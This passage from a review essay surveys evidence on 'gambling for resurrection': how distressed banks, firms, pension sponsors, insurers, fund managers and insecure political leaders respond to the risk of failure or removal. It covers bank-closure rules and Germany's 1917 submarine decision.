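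Ben-David and colleagues have made their claims more cautious since 2019. In the May 2019 version, they wrote that none of their results was consistent with gambling for resurrection. They dropped the phrase from the title that December, when the paper became *Distressed Banks, Debt Overhang, and Regulation* (Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz, 2019). In the 2020 version, they conclude that moral hazard, the incentive to take risks when someone else bears the cost, does not on average dominate what distressed banks do, but they think some distressed banks probably take more risk. They add that banks might have cut risk even further without the incentive, since the data show only the net result. The main numbers changed less. In the 2019 introduction, they reported that the equity ratio rose by 0.55 points in the late 2000s, while in the later version they report a rise of 0.8 points in ordinary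 years and a smaller rise during the crisis.

### Studies that find gambling

Koudstaal and van Wijnbergen (2012), in *On Risk, Leverage and Banks*, reached the opposite conclusion about US banks between 1993 and 2010. They measured a bank's risk by how much its return on assets varied over five quarters. Returns became more volatile after a bank's share price fell, and at banks with unusually large reserves for bad loans. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, highly indebted banks responded more strongly to falls in their share price.

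Koudstaal and van Wijnbergen also found signs that owners gained from risk at creditors' expense. Among highly indebted banks, riskier ones had more valuable shares, but only when debts exceeded about 97 percent of assets. The option model predicts a similar pattern. Riskier banks also had worse short-term credit ratings once debts passed about 92 percent of assets.

Their measure of risk has a serious weakness because returns can become volatile without any new decision by the bank. Suppose a bank made poor property loans in 2006. Its share price might fall in 2007 as investors noticed, and its returns might become erratic in 2008 as borrowers defaulted, even if its managers had stopped taking risks. This delay could also explain why earnings became steadier in one study and more volatile in the other. Share prices often fall before losses reach a bank's accounts, whereas Ben-David and colleagues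 select banks whose accounts already look bad.

*Who Borrows from the Lender of Last Resort?* (Drechsler, Drechsel and colleagues, 2016) provides more direct evidence of banks' decisions. It uses data on European Central Bank loans during the euro-area debt crisis and on the collateral banks pledged, which the central bank could keep if a bank failed to repay. Weakly capitalized banks borrowed more than strong ones and pledged riskier collateral. They also used the loans to buy risky assets such as the bonds of distressed governments, so these assets moved from strong banks to weak ones.

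This is some of the clearest evidence of risk-shifting by weak banks, because they bought risky assets while stronger banks sold them. Owners had a particular reason to accept the risk of their own government's bonds, because if the government defaulted, the bank would probably fail whether it held a few of the bonds or many. But Drechsler and colleagues concluded that governments had also encouraged some of the purchases.

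Weak banks in Japan took risks by lending more to borrowers who were struggling to repay their old loans. *Unnatural Selection* (Peek and Rosengren, 2005) found that Japanese banks in the 1990s tended to lend more to firms in the worst condition, especially when the bank's own capital was close to the legal minimum. A bank that demanded repayment would have had to record a loss, whereas a new loan let the borrower keep paying interest on the old one. *Zombie Lending and Depressed Restructuring in Japan* (Caballero, Hoshi and Kashyap, 2008) found that healthy firms invested and hired less in industries where banks kept many failing firms in business.

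These banks stood to gain if their borrowers recovered and added to their creditors' losses if the borrowers did not, so the practice resembles a gamble. But many managers may only have wanted to postpone an embarrassing loss. Loan records do not show which motive the managers had, because both lead to the same decision.

Ben-David and colleagues cite studies of other banks, with mixed results. Baldursson and Portes found that Icelandic banks refinanced loans to their owners and other large borrowers after financial markets seized up in August 2007. Bonaccorsi di Patti and Kashyap studied Italian banks whose profits had collapsed. About a third recovered, and those were the banks that cut credit to their riskiest borrowers.

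In the most recent case, interest rates rose quickly in 2022 and banks' fixed-rate loans and bonds lost value, as at the start of the thrift crisis. Banks can protect themselves with interest-rate swaps, contracts that pay out when rates go up. Jiang, Matvos and colleagues (2023) found in *Limited Hedging and Gambling for Resurrection by U.S. Banks During the 2022 Monetary Tightening?* that swaps covered only about 6 percent of the banking system's assets. Banks that relied most on uninsured deposits sold or reduced this protection as rates rose.

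Selling their protection against rising interest rates let these banks report a profit but left them exposed to further increases. Their owners would gain if rates fell, while depositors and the deposit insurer would bear much of the loss if rates kept rising. Jiang and colleagues compared this to gambling for resurrection, although a manager who expected rates to fall would have made the same choice. To distinguish between these explanations, we would need to know whether safer banks with the same forecast kept their protection.

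### The years before a bank fails

Correia, Luck and Verner (2025), in *Failing Banks*, assembled balance sheets for about 37,000 US banks from 1863 to 2024, of which more than 5,000 failed. Failing banks typically grew quickly and then shrank during their last ten years, and their losses often followed rapid lending. In the data since 1959, the share of bad loans rose by 10 percentage points in the five years before failure, while equity as a share of assets fell by 8 points.

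This sequence fits solvent banks taking too much risk, as in the model by Hellmann and colleagues, better than it fits insolvent banks making a last desperate bet. But Correia and colleagues did not test for gambling, and a late bet by a minority of banks could easily disappear in these averages.

Failing banks also relied more and more on expensive funding, such as fixed-term deposits and borrowing from financial markets. A gambling bank might borrow this way to keep growing. But Correia and colleagues note that banks may also need such funding to cover losses or replace depositors who have left, so it is not a reliable sign of gambling.

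Their results do show that many weak banks had time to gamble. A bank among the worst 5 percent for both insolvency risk and reliance on expensive funding had a more than 25 percent chance of failing within three years. Anyone could have calculated this risk from published accounts, but depositors and supervisors were often slow to react. Before federal deposit insurance began in the 1930s, the authorities who wound up failed national banks recovered an average of 52 percent of the assets' stated value. Correia and colleagues infer that most banks that failed after a run were already insolvent before it. *Bank Failures* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026), their review of the wider evidence, also concludes that failures almost always involve weak finances, with or without a run.

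### How both sets of findings can hold

An average can hide a dangerous minority of banks. If 90 of 100 equally sized distressed banks shrink by 12 percent and the other 10 grow by 25 percent, the average change is a decline of 8.3 percent, the same figure that Ben-David and colleagues report for 1985–1994. That average describes the typical bank well, but the ten that grew might cause most of an insurer's losses.

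Distress is also much milder than the condition in the 95/100 example. The average distressed bank still had positive equity in its accounts, and most did not fail. Their owners usually had something to lose and a reasonable chance of keeping it by playing safe, and the theory predicts caution in that case. The results are much weaker evidence about banks that could survive only through a lucky bet.

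The main results could also miss banks that gambled and quickly failed, because a bank had to survive for a year after its distressed quarter to be included. Ben-David and colleagues repeated the analysis over a single quarter, which gives banks less time to drop out, and found similar though less precise results. They also found that distressed banks that later failed had cut assets, debts and staff too, but their losses used up equity faster than they could shrink, and most did not raise more equity.

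Between 1985 and 1994, banks that later failed paid higher deposit rates than distressed banks that survived. They may have been trying to attract money for a gamble or to keep worried depositors. The second explanation is more likely for most of them because their assets were shrinking at the time.

Some gambling may not appear in a bank's accounts. A bank that lends a failing borrower the money to pay its interest can report the loan as performing, so this practice, which economists found in Japan, would make the bank look safer. A bank can also shrink while moving what remains into riskier assets. The regulators' measure of asset risk fell at distressed banks in 2005–2014, but it gives the same weight to loans that may differ greatly in risk. Ben-David and colleagues think widespread hidden risk is unlikely, because banks would have to keep it from showing up in several measures and hide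 it from the firms that trade with them.

Regulators may have stopped many banks that wanted to gamble. An examiner can force a bank to recognize losses, stop paying dividends or limit its growth. If examiners did this often enough, the average bank would look cautious even if its owners wanted to gamble. Thrifts in the early 1980s had more freedom, as did euro-area banks whose governments wanted them to buy bonds. But regulation cannot explain everything in the US data, because Ben-David and colleagues got much the same results when they excluded banks under the strictest capital restrictions.

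### Early-closure rules

If insolvent banks gamble because regulators leave them open, an obvious remedy is to close them sooner. Congress adopted this approach in the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) Improvement Act of 1991, partly because it believed that gambling had worsened the thrift crisis. The act introduced prompt corrective action, a set of rules that restrict a bank more tightly as its capital falls.

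An undercapitalized bank must submit a plan for restoring its capital, and it may not pay dividends or take deposits through brokers. If its tangible equity falls to 2 percent of its assets or less, regulators generally have 90 days to close it or justify doing something else. The aim is to act while the bank is still solvent, so that its owners have something to lose and the insurer has little to pay. The earlier restrictions matter because the threat of closure alone could encourage owners to gamble, and the restrictions leave them fewer ways to do so.

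Distressed banks became more cautious after the act passed. Ben-David and colleagues estimated that before 1991 equity ratios rose by 0.6 to 1.0 percentage points a year more at distressed banks than at other banks, and that this difference then grew by more than half. The recession of the early 1990s and new international capital rules arrived at about the same time as the act, so it is hard to say how much of that growth the act caused. In 2005–2014, with the act fully in force, the difference was smaller again, and Ben-David and colleagues could not explain why.

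Koudstaal and van Wijnbergen found that banks with more insured deposits did not take more risk, and suggested that the threat of early closure was the reason. Their data begin in 1993, so they could not compare the same banks before and after the rules changed.

The 2008 financial crisis was a harsher test of the rules. The US Government Accountability Office (2011), in *Modified Prompt Corrective Action Framework Would Improve Effectiveness*, found that every bank that underwent prompt corrective action for lack of capital and then failed caused a loss to the insurance fund. As a share of assets, these losses were about as large as those from failed banks that had not.

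*Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) offers a likely reason. Only about a quarter of the banks that failed between 2000 and 2023 had faced prompt corrective action first. The rules depend on the equity that a bank reports, and troubled banks are slow to report losses. Corrections that failing banks made after examinations account for up to half of the fall in their reported equity in the five years before failure. An automatic rule therefore still needs examiners to find the losses. The thrift regulators' generous accounting had created a more extreme form of the same problem.

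Correia and colleagues also estimated the effects of stricter supervision. Some US banks alternate between state examiners and federal ones, who tend to be tougher. When the 2008 crisis began, chance largely determined which examiner each of these banks had, and those with a strict one stayed under closer supervision throughout the crisis. These banks recognized more losses and paid lower dividends. They were also 3.2 percentage points more likely to fail, a large increase in a sample where 3.4 percent of banks failed. Regulators had evidently allowed some similar banks with more lenient examiners to stay open.

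Among banks that failed, those under strict supervision closed about a year sooner and cost the insurance fund around 9 percent less relative to their assets, at a time when an average failure cost about 23 percent of assets. Preventing gambling is one possible reason for the lower cost, but Correia and colleagues give three others: these banks had kept more of their earnings, they may have been healthier when they closed, and better accounts may have made them easier to sell. The saving therefore shows that early closure reduces the insurer's costs, but not how much gambling it prevents.

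Banks under tougher examiners also lent less during the crisis, and the reduction included business loans, which had lower default rates than other lending. Regulators who act quickly may stop an insolvent bank from gambling, but they may also cut off credit to sound borrowers during a recession.

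## What failing firms, insurers and fund managers have done

Ordinary firms have no deposit insurance, and no examiner can order them to close, so their lenders have to protect themselves. The managers who choose the investments often own little of the firm. Owners may therefore want a gamble that lenders block or managers refuse.

### Investment by distressed firms

Eisdorfer (2008), in *Empirical Evidence of Risk Shifting in Financially Distressed Firms*, used four decades of data on US firms to measure how investment responds to volatility. A healthy firm usually has reason to wait in uncertain times, because it cannot easily undo an investment such as a factory. The owners of a distressed firm can gain from volatility, so they may prefer to invest at once. Eisdorfer found that distressed firms did invest more when volatility was high, and that their investments created less value in those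 periods. Both results are consistent with risk-shifting, but total investment is an indirect measure of risk, since a firm can increase it by choosing either safe projects or long shots.

Gilje (2016), in *Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting*, found a more direct measure in the oil and gas industry. US firms must report separately what they spend on exploratory wells, which look for new fields, and on development wells, which they drill in proven ones. Among the 184 firms in the study, 26.4 percent of exploratory wells failed, compared with 4.3 percent of development wells. But in 13 percent of the yearly observations, a firm discovered reserves worth at least ten times what it had spent on exploring. A well usually takes one to a few months to drill, so a large discovery could come in time to save a firm, and distressed firms that gamble should be especially likely to do it through exploration.

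They took less risk instead. Between 1997 and 2010 the average firm put 32 percent of its investment into exploration and unproven land. The table applies Gilje's estimates, from a 2015 draft, to a firm that would otherwise have spent that average share.

| Firm's situation | Fall relative to the average | Resulting share |
|---|---|---|
| Debt relative to firm value one standard deviation higher | 8.5% | about 29% |
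| Debt in the top quarter of the sample | 21.6% | about 25% |
| One year before bankruptcy | 23.8% | about 24% |

The bankruptcy estimate rests on only 16 cases. The other two estimates could reflect reverse causation, because a firm that plans to explore less may feel able to borrow more.

To deal with this, Gilje used the collapses in oil and gas prices in 1998 and 2008. In January 2008, the futures price for December oil was $94, but the actual price that December was $41. The collapse hurt some firms more than others, depending on how much oil and how much gas they already owned. Gilje compared the worst-hit firms with others that had started with similar debts. In the 2015 draft, the estimated probability of default rose from 3 to 44 percent for the worst-hit firms and from 4 to 18 percent for the comparison group. Relative to that group, the worst-hit firms cut the share they spent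 on exploration by an amount equal to 75 percent of the average share. This is far more than the other estimates, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

The cuts were concentrated in firms with more bank debt, debt due sooner, and stricter loan covenants. A covenant is a term in a loan contract, such as a limit on debt relative to earnings. If a firm breaks one, the lender gains the right to intervene. None of the covenants mentioned exploration, but a firm close to breaking one has reason to avoid a run of dry wells. The covenants in Gilje's study were not randomly assigned, and firms that accept strict ones may be more cautious anyway.

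In *In the Path of the Storm*, Aretz, Banerjee and Pryshchepa (2019) found that some distressed US industrial firms did gamble after a hurricane struck them. Moderately distressed firms moved into riskier and less valuable lines of business by closing safe divisions that investors valued highly, and they later failed at abnormally high rates. Highly distressed firms did not make this shift. Aretz and colleagues attribute the difference to creditors, who gain control when a firm breaks its covenants.

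This is close to what risk-shifting theory describes, because the firms gave up value as well as safety. Alternatively, firms short of cash after a storm may have sold whatever they could sell most easily, which would tend to be their best divisions.

The two studies' findings differ on what moderately troubled firms do, but lenders play a similar role in both. According to option models, owners of the most distressed firms have the strongest reason to gamble. But lenders may be making the decisions by then, so caution at a nearly bankrupt firm is weak evidence about what its owners wanted.

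Avoiding risk can also waste money. *Drilling and Debt* (Gilje, Loutskina and Murphy, 2020), a study of 69 oil and gas firms, found that highly indebted firms completed projects early, especially before they renegotiated their loans, even though this reduced the projects' long-run returns. The likely reason is that a finished well makes better collateral, which would help the firms keep their lenders.

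### Pension funds of weak companies

A company that offers a defined benefit pension promises its employees fixed payments in retirement. Anantharaman and Lee (2014), in *Managerial Risk Taking Incentives and Corporate Pension Policy*, compare these employees to the firm's creditors, since both are owed fixed amounts. The company invests money to cover the promise and has to make up any shortfall. In the United States, the Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation (PBGC) insures the pensions in case the company fails.

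A company near bankruptcy could therefore put its pension fund into shares. If the shares rose, the company would have to contribute less later, but if they fell and it went bankrupt, the PBGC and the pensioners would bear much of the loss.

Rauh (2009), in *Risk Shifting versus Risk Management*, found that US companies mostly took less risk with their pension funds when their finances were weak. Companies with poorly funded plans and weak credit ratings kept more of the money in government debt and cash, while those with well-funded plans and strong ratings held more shares. The same pattern appeared within individual companies over time, so differences between cautious and bold companies don't fully explain it. Rauh argues that companies wanted to avoid the costs of financial distress, because a fall in the fund can oblige a company to pay in more money just when it has little to spare.

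*Risk shifting in pension investment* challenges this conclusion, arguing that gambling pays only if the company is in distress and its pension plan is severely underfunded. A healthy company has to cover the plan's losses itself, and losses in a plan with enough money first use up assets that would have reduced the company's own bill. Further losses fall mainly on the insurer only when both the company and the plan are in trouble. The study found signs of risk-shifting in plans that met both conditions, and less of it in the United Kingdom, where riskier plans pay more for pension insurance.

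Rauh's result can hold for the typical weak company even if this smaller group gambles. The disagreement over distressed banks is similar, because an average across banks could also hide the behavior of those with the least to lose.

More recent work suggests that pressure on companies can encourage risk-taking. Ioannidou, Pinto and Wang (2026), in *Corporate Pension Risk-Taking in a Low Interest Rate Environment*, found that pension funds reduced risk after companies received regulatory relief. The reduction was largest in plans whose sponsoring companies were short of money, although the relief had not changed the underlying economic conditions.

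### Insurers after the 2008 crisis

Divya Kirti's *When gambling for resurrection is too risky* (2017) makes the most direct case for continuation value. It compared US insurers that suffered heavily in the 2008 financial crisis with those that suffered less. The hard-hit insurers reduced their risk-taking relative to the others, and the same method gave similar results for banks.

Capital rules may be one reason hard-hit insurers reduced risk. Regulators require less capital against safe assets, so an insurer that is short of capital can ease the shortage by selling risky ones. But these insurers also reduced risk among assets that the rules treated identically. For example, US rules at the time required the same capital for a bond rated AAA, the top rating, as for one rated A, so moving from A to AAA brought no regulatory benefit. Kirti also thought informal pressure from regulators was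 an unlikely cause, because individual states supervise US insurers.

Kirti found these explanations insufficient and attributed the insurers' caution to continuation value. An insurer that survives can keep earning from its existing customers and sell new policies for decades, and a gamble could lose it that business. Buyers also care about its safety, because a life insurance policy is worth little if the company fails before it pays out.

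Kirti argues by ruling out other causes, but some remain possible. For example, credit rating agencies may have pushed weak insurers towards safer bonds. That would partly support Kirti's explanation, since a lower rating hurts an insurer mainly by driving away future customers. A sharper test would compare equally damaged insurers to see whether those with more future business to lose cut risk further.

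### Fund managers who fear for their jobs or want a bonus

Mutual fund managers usually earn a fee that grows with the size of the fund. A manager who is behind rivals halfway through the year has a reason to take risks, because a strong finish would attract new investors and raise the manager's pay. But a very poor finish could get the manager fired, which usually discourages risk-taking.

Suppose a manager is 3 percentage points behind the market. The manager earns a bonus worth B for finishing at least 5 points ahead, but is dismissed and loses J for finishing more than 8 points behind. A cautious portfolio is equally likely to gain or lose 2 points against the market, and a bold one is equally likely to gain or lose 10.

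The cautious portfolio ends 1 or 5 points behind, so the manager keeps the job but earns no bonus. The bold one ends 7 points ahead or 13 behind, and is worth (B − J)/2 to the manager. The manager chooses it only if the bonus (B) is worth more than the loss from dismissal (J). Fear of dismissal makes the manager take less risk here because the cautious portfolio is enough to keep the job.

If the manager is 12 points behind, the cautious portfolio ends 10 or 14 points behind, and either result leads to dismissal. The bold portfolio has an even chance of ending only 2 points behind, which saves the manager's job. The same fear of dismissal now gives the manager a reason to take more risk, which is called gambling for resurrection.

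Kempf, Ruenzi and Thiele (2009), in *Employment risk, compensation incentives, and managerial risk taking*, separated the two incentives by comparing rising and falling markets. When share prices fall, fund companies close more funds and dismiss more managers, and new jobs are scarce. When prices rise, investors put more money into the best funds and bonuses grow. The study used 18,924 yearly observations of US share funds from 1980 to 2003. The market was down by midyear in seven of those years, when Kempf and colleagues expected the threat of dismissal to matter more.

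They used the earlier volatility of the shares each fund held to estimate how much risk its manager intended to take. Otherwise a fund could appear to take more risk simply because the shares it already held had become more volatile.

In rising markets, managers who were behind increased risk more than those who were ahead, but in falling markets they increased it less. The gap between the best and worst managers in falling markets equalled 10.5 percent of the average fund's risk. The results were statistically significant in the expected direction in 17 of the 24 years and in the opposite direction in one. When Kempf and colleagues combined all the years, the effect was almost exactly zero, because the two incentives cancelled out.

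Part of this pattern could come from funds drifting back towards a normal level of risk. Funds that do badly in a falling market probably held riskier shares to begin with, so they would then cut risk. Funds that do badly in a rising market probably held safer shares, so they would increase it. Kempf and colleagues found that managers cut back when their funds turned out riskier than they had intended, but the main result remained after they allowed for this.

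They left managers who were hopelessly behind out of their analysis. They accepted that such a manager might gamble for resurrection, but only if the manager ignored the chance of finding another job. Finishing 14 points behind might cost a manager the current job, while finishing 22 points behind might end the manager's career. The gamble is less attractive when the manager can lose more than the current job.

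*Fund Flows, Performance, Managerial Career Concerns, and Risk Taking* found evidence that some managers gamble anyway. In a large sample of mutual funds, the link between past performance and risk was roughly U-shaped, with managers far behind or far ahead of their rivals more likely to increase risk than those in the middle. Those far behind were also more likely to lose their jobs, while those far ahead had little to fear. This fits the example above, in which the threat of dismissal encourages caution only while being cautious can still save the job.

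### Attention and rigidity under threat

James March and Zur Shapira offered a psychological explanation for why the same manager might be bold one month and cautious the next. In *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking* (1987) and a mathematical model published in 1992, they argued that managers compare their position with a target, such as last year's profit, and with the point at which the firm would fail. A manager who has missed the target and is thinking about it takes more risk to catch up. If the same manager starts to think about survival, he or she sees risk as a way to fail and takes less of it as failure gets closer.

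In option models, the firm's finances and the available bets determine the choice. In March and Shapira's theory, two managers whose firms have identical finances could choose differently because they are paying attention to different things. This theory is hard to test because company records rarely show what a manager was thinking about. Unless researchers specify in advance when attention will shift, they can use the theory to explain either boldness or caution after the fact.

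In *Threat-Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* (1981), Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton argued more generally that people and organisations under threat tend to take in less information, leave decisions to fewer people, and fall back on what they already know how to do. This can work well against a familiar threat, but it works badly if conditions have changed, because the old routine may be causing the failure. A rigid firm is therefore not necessarily safe. If it keeps making a product nobody wants, it may go bankrupt without taking any new gamble.

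Tests of these ideas have given mixed results. In *Less Likely to Fail* (2006), Pino Audia and Henrich Greve studied Japanese shipbuilders, treating shipyard expansion as a risky decision. When performance fell below target, small firms expanded less, while large firms expanded as much as before or more. This fits March and Shapira's theory if managers of small firms, which have fewer reserves, start thinking about survival sooner.

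The fund managers in the study by Kempf and colleagues also behaved as March and Shapira would predict, but managers who weighed the chance of a bonus against the risk of losing their job would have behaved the same way. The U-shaped pattern is harder to explain, because the managers in most danger should have been the most cautious. The hurricane study found that risk-taking increased at moderate distress but not at high distress. This difference looks like a change of attention, although Aretz and colleagues had evidence that creditors caused it.

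Gilje's oil firms shifted toward fields they already knew, as Staw and colleagues might expect, but their total investment stayed close to that of the comparison firms. The shift was larger at firms with strict covenants, which suggests that lenders also influenced it.

### When owners and managers want different things

Jensen and Meckling's entrepreneur both owned and ran the firm. In most large firms, a manager makes the decision and shareholders collect most of the gain. A manager usually has only one career, so he can't spread his risk the way shareholders can by investing in many firms.

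Suppose the figures in the 95/100 example are in millions of dollars, and a manager who owns 2 percent of the bank decides whether to bet. The owners expect to gain $6 million from the bet, so the manager's share of that gain is $0.12 million. Suppose the manager's future earnings are worth $3 million if the bank survives, $2 million if it closes in an orderly way, and $1 million if it collapses after a reckless bet. Playing safe leads to an orderly closure, which leaves the manager with $2 million. The bet gives the manager an expected $1.4 million in earnings plus $0.12 million from the shares, so the manager refuses it. With these numbers, the manager would need to own more than 10 percent of the bank to prefer the bet.

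Kempf and colleagues cite evidence that managers of industrial firms take less risk when they are more likely to lose their jobs. If so, some of the caution seen in studies of distressed firms comes from managers protecting their careers, even where the owners would gain from a gamble.

Owners can change this by paying managers in share options, which have a one-sided payoff like that of the owners' stake. A large enough grant can outweigh a manager's concern for their future career.

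## What political leaders at risk of losing power have done

Downs and Rocke built their model around a problem voters face in foreign affairs. Shareholders can tie a manager's pay to results by contract, but voters can only keep a leader or remove him, and they usually have to choose without knowing what he knew when he made his decision.

### Voters who can judge only by results

In the model, the head of state knows more than voters do about how a war is likely to go. Voters also don't know whether he is adventurous or timid. They want him to fight the wars they would choose and no others. Since they can't tell whether a decision was sensible when he made it, they have to judge him by how the war turns out. A simple rule is to remove any leader who loses.

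Suppose a leader knows that his country has only a 10 percent chance of winning a war. Settling now would cost the country 10. Fighting on would gain it 20 if it won and cost it 40 if it lost, for an expected loss of 34. Voters who knew these odds would settle. But the leader values staying in office at 100 and losing office at zero, and voters will remove him after any defeat, including a settlement. Settling is therefore worth nothing to him, while fighting on is worth an expected 10. Like the owners of an insolvent bank, he would be no worse off if the gamble failed than if he never took it.

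Voters could avoid this by forgiving some leaders who settle. This leader would settle if leaders who settled had a better than one in ten chance of staying in office and those who fought on and lost had none.

Forgiving defeat also has a drawback, because it makes starting a war less dangerous for the leader. Suppose a leader who is at peace and secure in office values staying in office at 100 and going to war at 20. If voters remove every leader who loses, he starts a war only when the chance of winning is above 80 percent. If they forgive half of all defeats, he starts one whenever the chance is above 60 percent.

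The strict rule also has drawbacks. A leader who fights a war that voters fully approve of, and that has an 80 percent chance of success, still has a 20 percent chance of losing his job for it. A timid leader who gets no satisfaction from war would refuse to fight even with a 95 percent chance of success, although voters might want him to. Downs and Rocke treat gambling for resurrection as another side effect of the rule, because the threat of removal that stops a leader from starting a bad war also stops him from ending one.

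### What happens to leaders after they lose office

In this example, losing office is the worst thing that can happen to the leader. The political scientist Hein Goemans argued in *War and Punishment* (2000) that the leader's fate after leaving office also matters. Some leaders retire, while others are exiled, imprisoned or killed.

Suppose a leader in the same war values office at 100, a free private life at 40, and exile, prison or death at zero. He can settle and accept a modest defeat, or fight on with a 10 percent chance of victory and a 90 percent chance of a heavy defeat.

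| Fate after a modest defeat | Fate after a heavy defeat | Value of settling | Value of fighting on | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in office | Punishment | 100 | 10 | Settles |
| Private life | Punishment | 40 | 10 | Settles |
| Private life | Private life | 40 | 46 | Fights on |
| Punishment | Punishment | 0 | 10 | Fights on |

Harsh punishment for a heavy defeat discourages gambling as long as the leader would fare better after a modest one. He gambles when both defeats lead to much the same fate. If that fate is private life, he gains only 6 by fighting on, and he would settle if a heavy defeat made his retirement even a little worse (below about 33). If he expects prison or death either way, the prospect of a heavier defeat doesn't deter him because it can't make his fate any worse.

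Goemans linked these fates to kinds of government. A dictator who can crush all opposition may survive a modest defeat. An elected leader may lose office but usually keeps his freedom. Governments in between exclude most people from power but do not repress them enough to be secure. Their leaders are likely to be punished severely even after a modest defeat, so Goemans expected them to fight on when other leaders would settle.

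Goemans drew his main evidence from the First World War, comparing Germany and Russia with Britain and France. A government that learns it is doing worse than expected would normally reduce its demands for peace. Goemans argued that Germany's rulers instead increased their demands as their prospects worsened, because a peace without gains would not have saved them.

### Germany's submarine decision of January 1917

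Goemans later developed the argument into a formal model with Mark Fey in *Risky but Rational* (2008). In Downs and Rocke's model, voters know less than the leader, and leaders differ in how much they like risk. Goemans and Fey showed that leaders can gamble even when neither condition holds.

Their model measures the outcome of a war on a scale from 0 to 1. The people who can keep or remove a leader, called the selectorate, are more likely to support him when the outcome is good. He stays if more than half of them do. In the simplest case, each of n people supports him with probability x, where x is the outcome for his country, and his chance of staying is approximately

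Φ(√n (x − ½)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The curve is S-shaped. It is nearly flat for terrible outcomes, steep around one half, and nearly flat again for good ones.

With a selectorate of 200, a leader who expects an outcome of 0.4 has about an 8 percent chance of staying in power. If he switches to a strategy that leads to 0.6 with probability two thirds and to 0 otherwise, the average outcome is still 0.4, but his chance of staying rises to about 61 percent. A leader who expects 0.6 has a 92 percent chance of staying. He refuses an even bet between 0.4 and 0.8 because it would cut that chance to 54 percent. Neither leader likes or dislikes risk for its own sake. The selectorate would do better to promise not to punish a leader who starts from a bad position, but nobody would believe the promise, because the selectorate would have no reason to keep it once the war was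 lost.

The winning side could prevent the gamble by offering terms good enough to keep the losing leader in office. In the model, whether it does depends on which side's selectorate cares more about the outcome. If the losing leader needs only a small concession to survive, the winning side offers it. If he needs a large one, granting it would endanger the winning side's own leader, who prefers to let the losing leader gamble.

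Goemans and Fey applied this to the winter of 1916–17. Germany's ruling elite of landowners, industrialists and officers feared the working class, whose Socialist party had become the largest in parliament before the war. They were unwilling to share power, so they hoped to reward the population with conquered land and avoid higher taxes by making their enemies pay for the war. Many of them believed that a peace without such gains would bring down the monarchy. British leaders could also stay in power by extending the vote, and in 1918 they did, more than doubling the electorate.

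By the end of 1916, German leaders expected to lose a long war. On 19 December, the British prime minister, David Lloyd George, demanded "complete restitution, full reparation, effectual guarantees". British leaders knew that Germany would refuse and might order its submarines to sink merchant ships without restriction.

Unrestricted submarine warfare was a high-variance strategy for Germany. It might cut off enough shipping to force Britain to negotiate, but it would probably bring the United States into the war. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, had long opposed it as an all-or-nothing bet. When he asked what would happen if the admirals were wrong, they asked him where Germany would be by autumn if it did not try. On 8 January 1917, Field Marshal Hindenburg summed up a meeting of military leaders by saying, "We count upon war with America". The Kaiser approved the campaign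 the next day, and within three months President Wilson asked Congress to declare war.

Goemans and Fey considered two rival explanations. Germany might have wanted to signal its resolve, but it had already launched submarine campaigns in 1915 and 1916 and backed down both times, so the British would have learned little from a third. German leaders might also have wanted gains large enough to protect them if their enemies broke a peace treaty. But their new demands were mostly economic, and they were willing to restore Belgium on conditions, even though doing so would have made Germany harder to defend.

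The records show clearly that German leaders knew the risk and saw no safer way to get the peace they wanted, but they show less clearly whose interests decided the matter. The admirals promised to weaken Britain before American troops could arrive, and anyone who believed them could have thought the campaign good for Germany. A patriotic chancellor who did not fear for his position might have taken the same chance if he thought Germany would otherwise be ruined. But Bethmann Hollweg also faced the more immediate threat of losing his job. A member of parliament wrote in his diary that the chancellor would not last long unless he gave in to the generals. Bethmann Hollweg may therefore have approved the gamble to keep his job that month, whatever he thought of its chances.

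To separate these motives, we would need to know what German leaders with the same military prospects would have done if defeat could not have cost them power. We cannot use Britain for this comparison because its leaders expected to win. Goemans and Fey also said they deliberately chose a case in which a gamble may have changed history, and that studying it could not replace a test on many cases.

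### Insecure leaders and the start of crises

The best-known test of the theory on many cases went against it. *Peace through Insecurity*, by Chiozza and Goemans, uses data on 1,505 leaders of 162 countries between 1919 and 1992. Each observation covers one leader in one year and records whether the leader lost office and whether the leader started an international crisis by threatening or using force. Organising the data by leader helps avoid attributing a crisis to the wrong person. In 1953, for example, the United States had two presidents, and Eisenhower, not Truman, started the crisis with Guatemala.

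A leader may start a conflict because he is insecure, but he may also be insecure because he is heading for a conflict that people fear or dislike. Simply comparing insecurity with conflict cannot show which caused the other. To address this possible reverse causation, Chiozza and Goemans estimated the effects in two stages. They first predicted each leader's risk of losing office and propensity to start a crisis from other facts about the leader and the country, then used each prediction to help explain the other outcome.

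This works only if some of those facts affect one outcome without directly affecting the other. Chiozza and Goemans assumed that a leader's age and how long leaders in the country usually stay in office affect the start of crises only through the risk of removal. They also assumed that the country's number of borders, its great-power status and the time since its last crisis affect the risk of removal only through the start of crises. The assumption about age is open to doubt, since older leaders may be more or less willing to fight for reasons unrelated to job security.

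On average, a leader had about a 1 percent chance of starting a crisis in a given year. Leaders with a low risk of losing office were roughly three times as likely to start one as leaders with a high risk. Democratic leaders had a 0.7 percent chance per year, about half that of autocrats. This difference disappeared once Chiozza and Goemans controlled for the risk of losing office, so they attributed it to democratic leaders' higher risk.

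If leaders gamble for resurrection, those at greater risk of losing power should start more crises, and winning should make them safer. Winning did make leaders safer, and so did a draw, but the prediction that leaders at greater risk would start more crises failed badly. A likely reason is that a leader facing an election may win it without a war and can retire in peace if he loses, while a failed war could deprive him of both the election and a peaceful retirement.

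The result is less relevant to Downs and Rocke's central case, in which a leader who is already losing a war has to decide whether to end it. The data cover only decisions to start new crises, not decisions to keep fighting, and a politician with poor poll numbers in peacetime has other ways to recover. Foreign governments may also avoid provoking a leader who seems to need a war, which would give him fewer chances to start one.

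Chiozza and Goemans had combined every way of losing office in a single measure, but their later work separates regular removals from forcible ones. A removal is regular if it follows the country's rules or customs, as when a leader loses an election or reaches the end of a term, and forcible if it breaks them, as in a coup or revolution. Goemans, Kristian Gleditsch and Chiozza compiled a dataset called Archigos that records how each leader left office and whether exile, prison or death followed within a year. Leaders removed by force are much more likely to suffer one of these fates.

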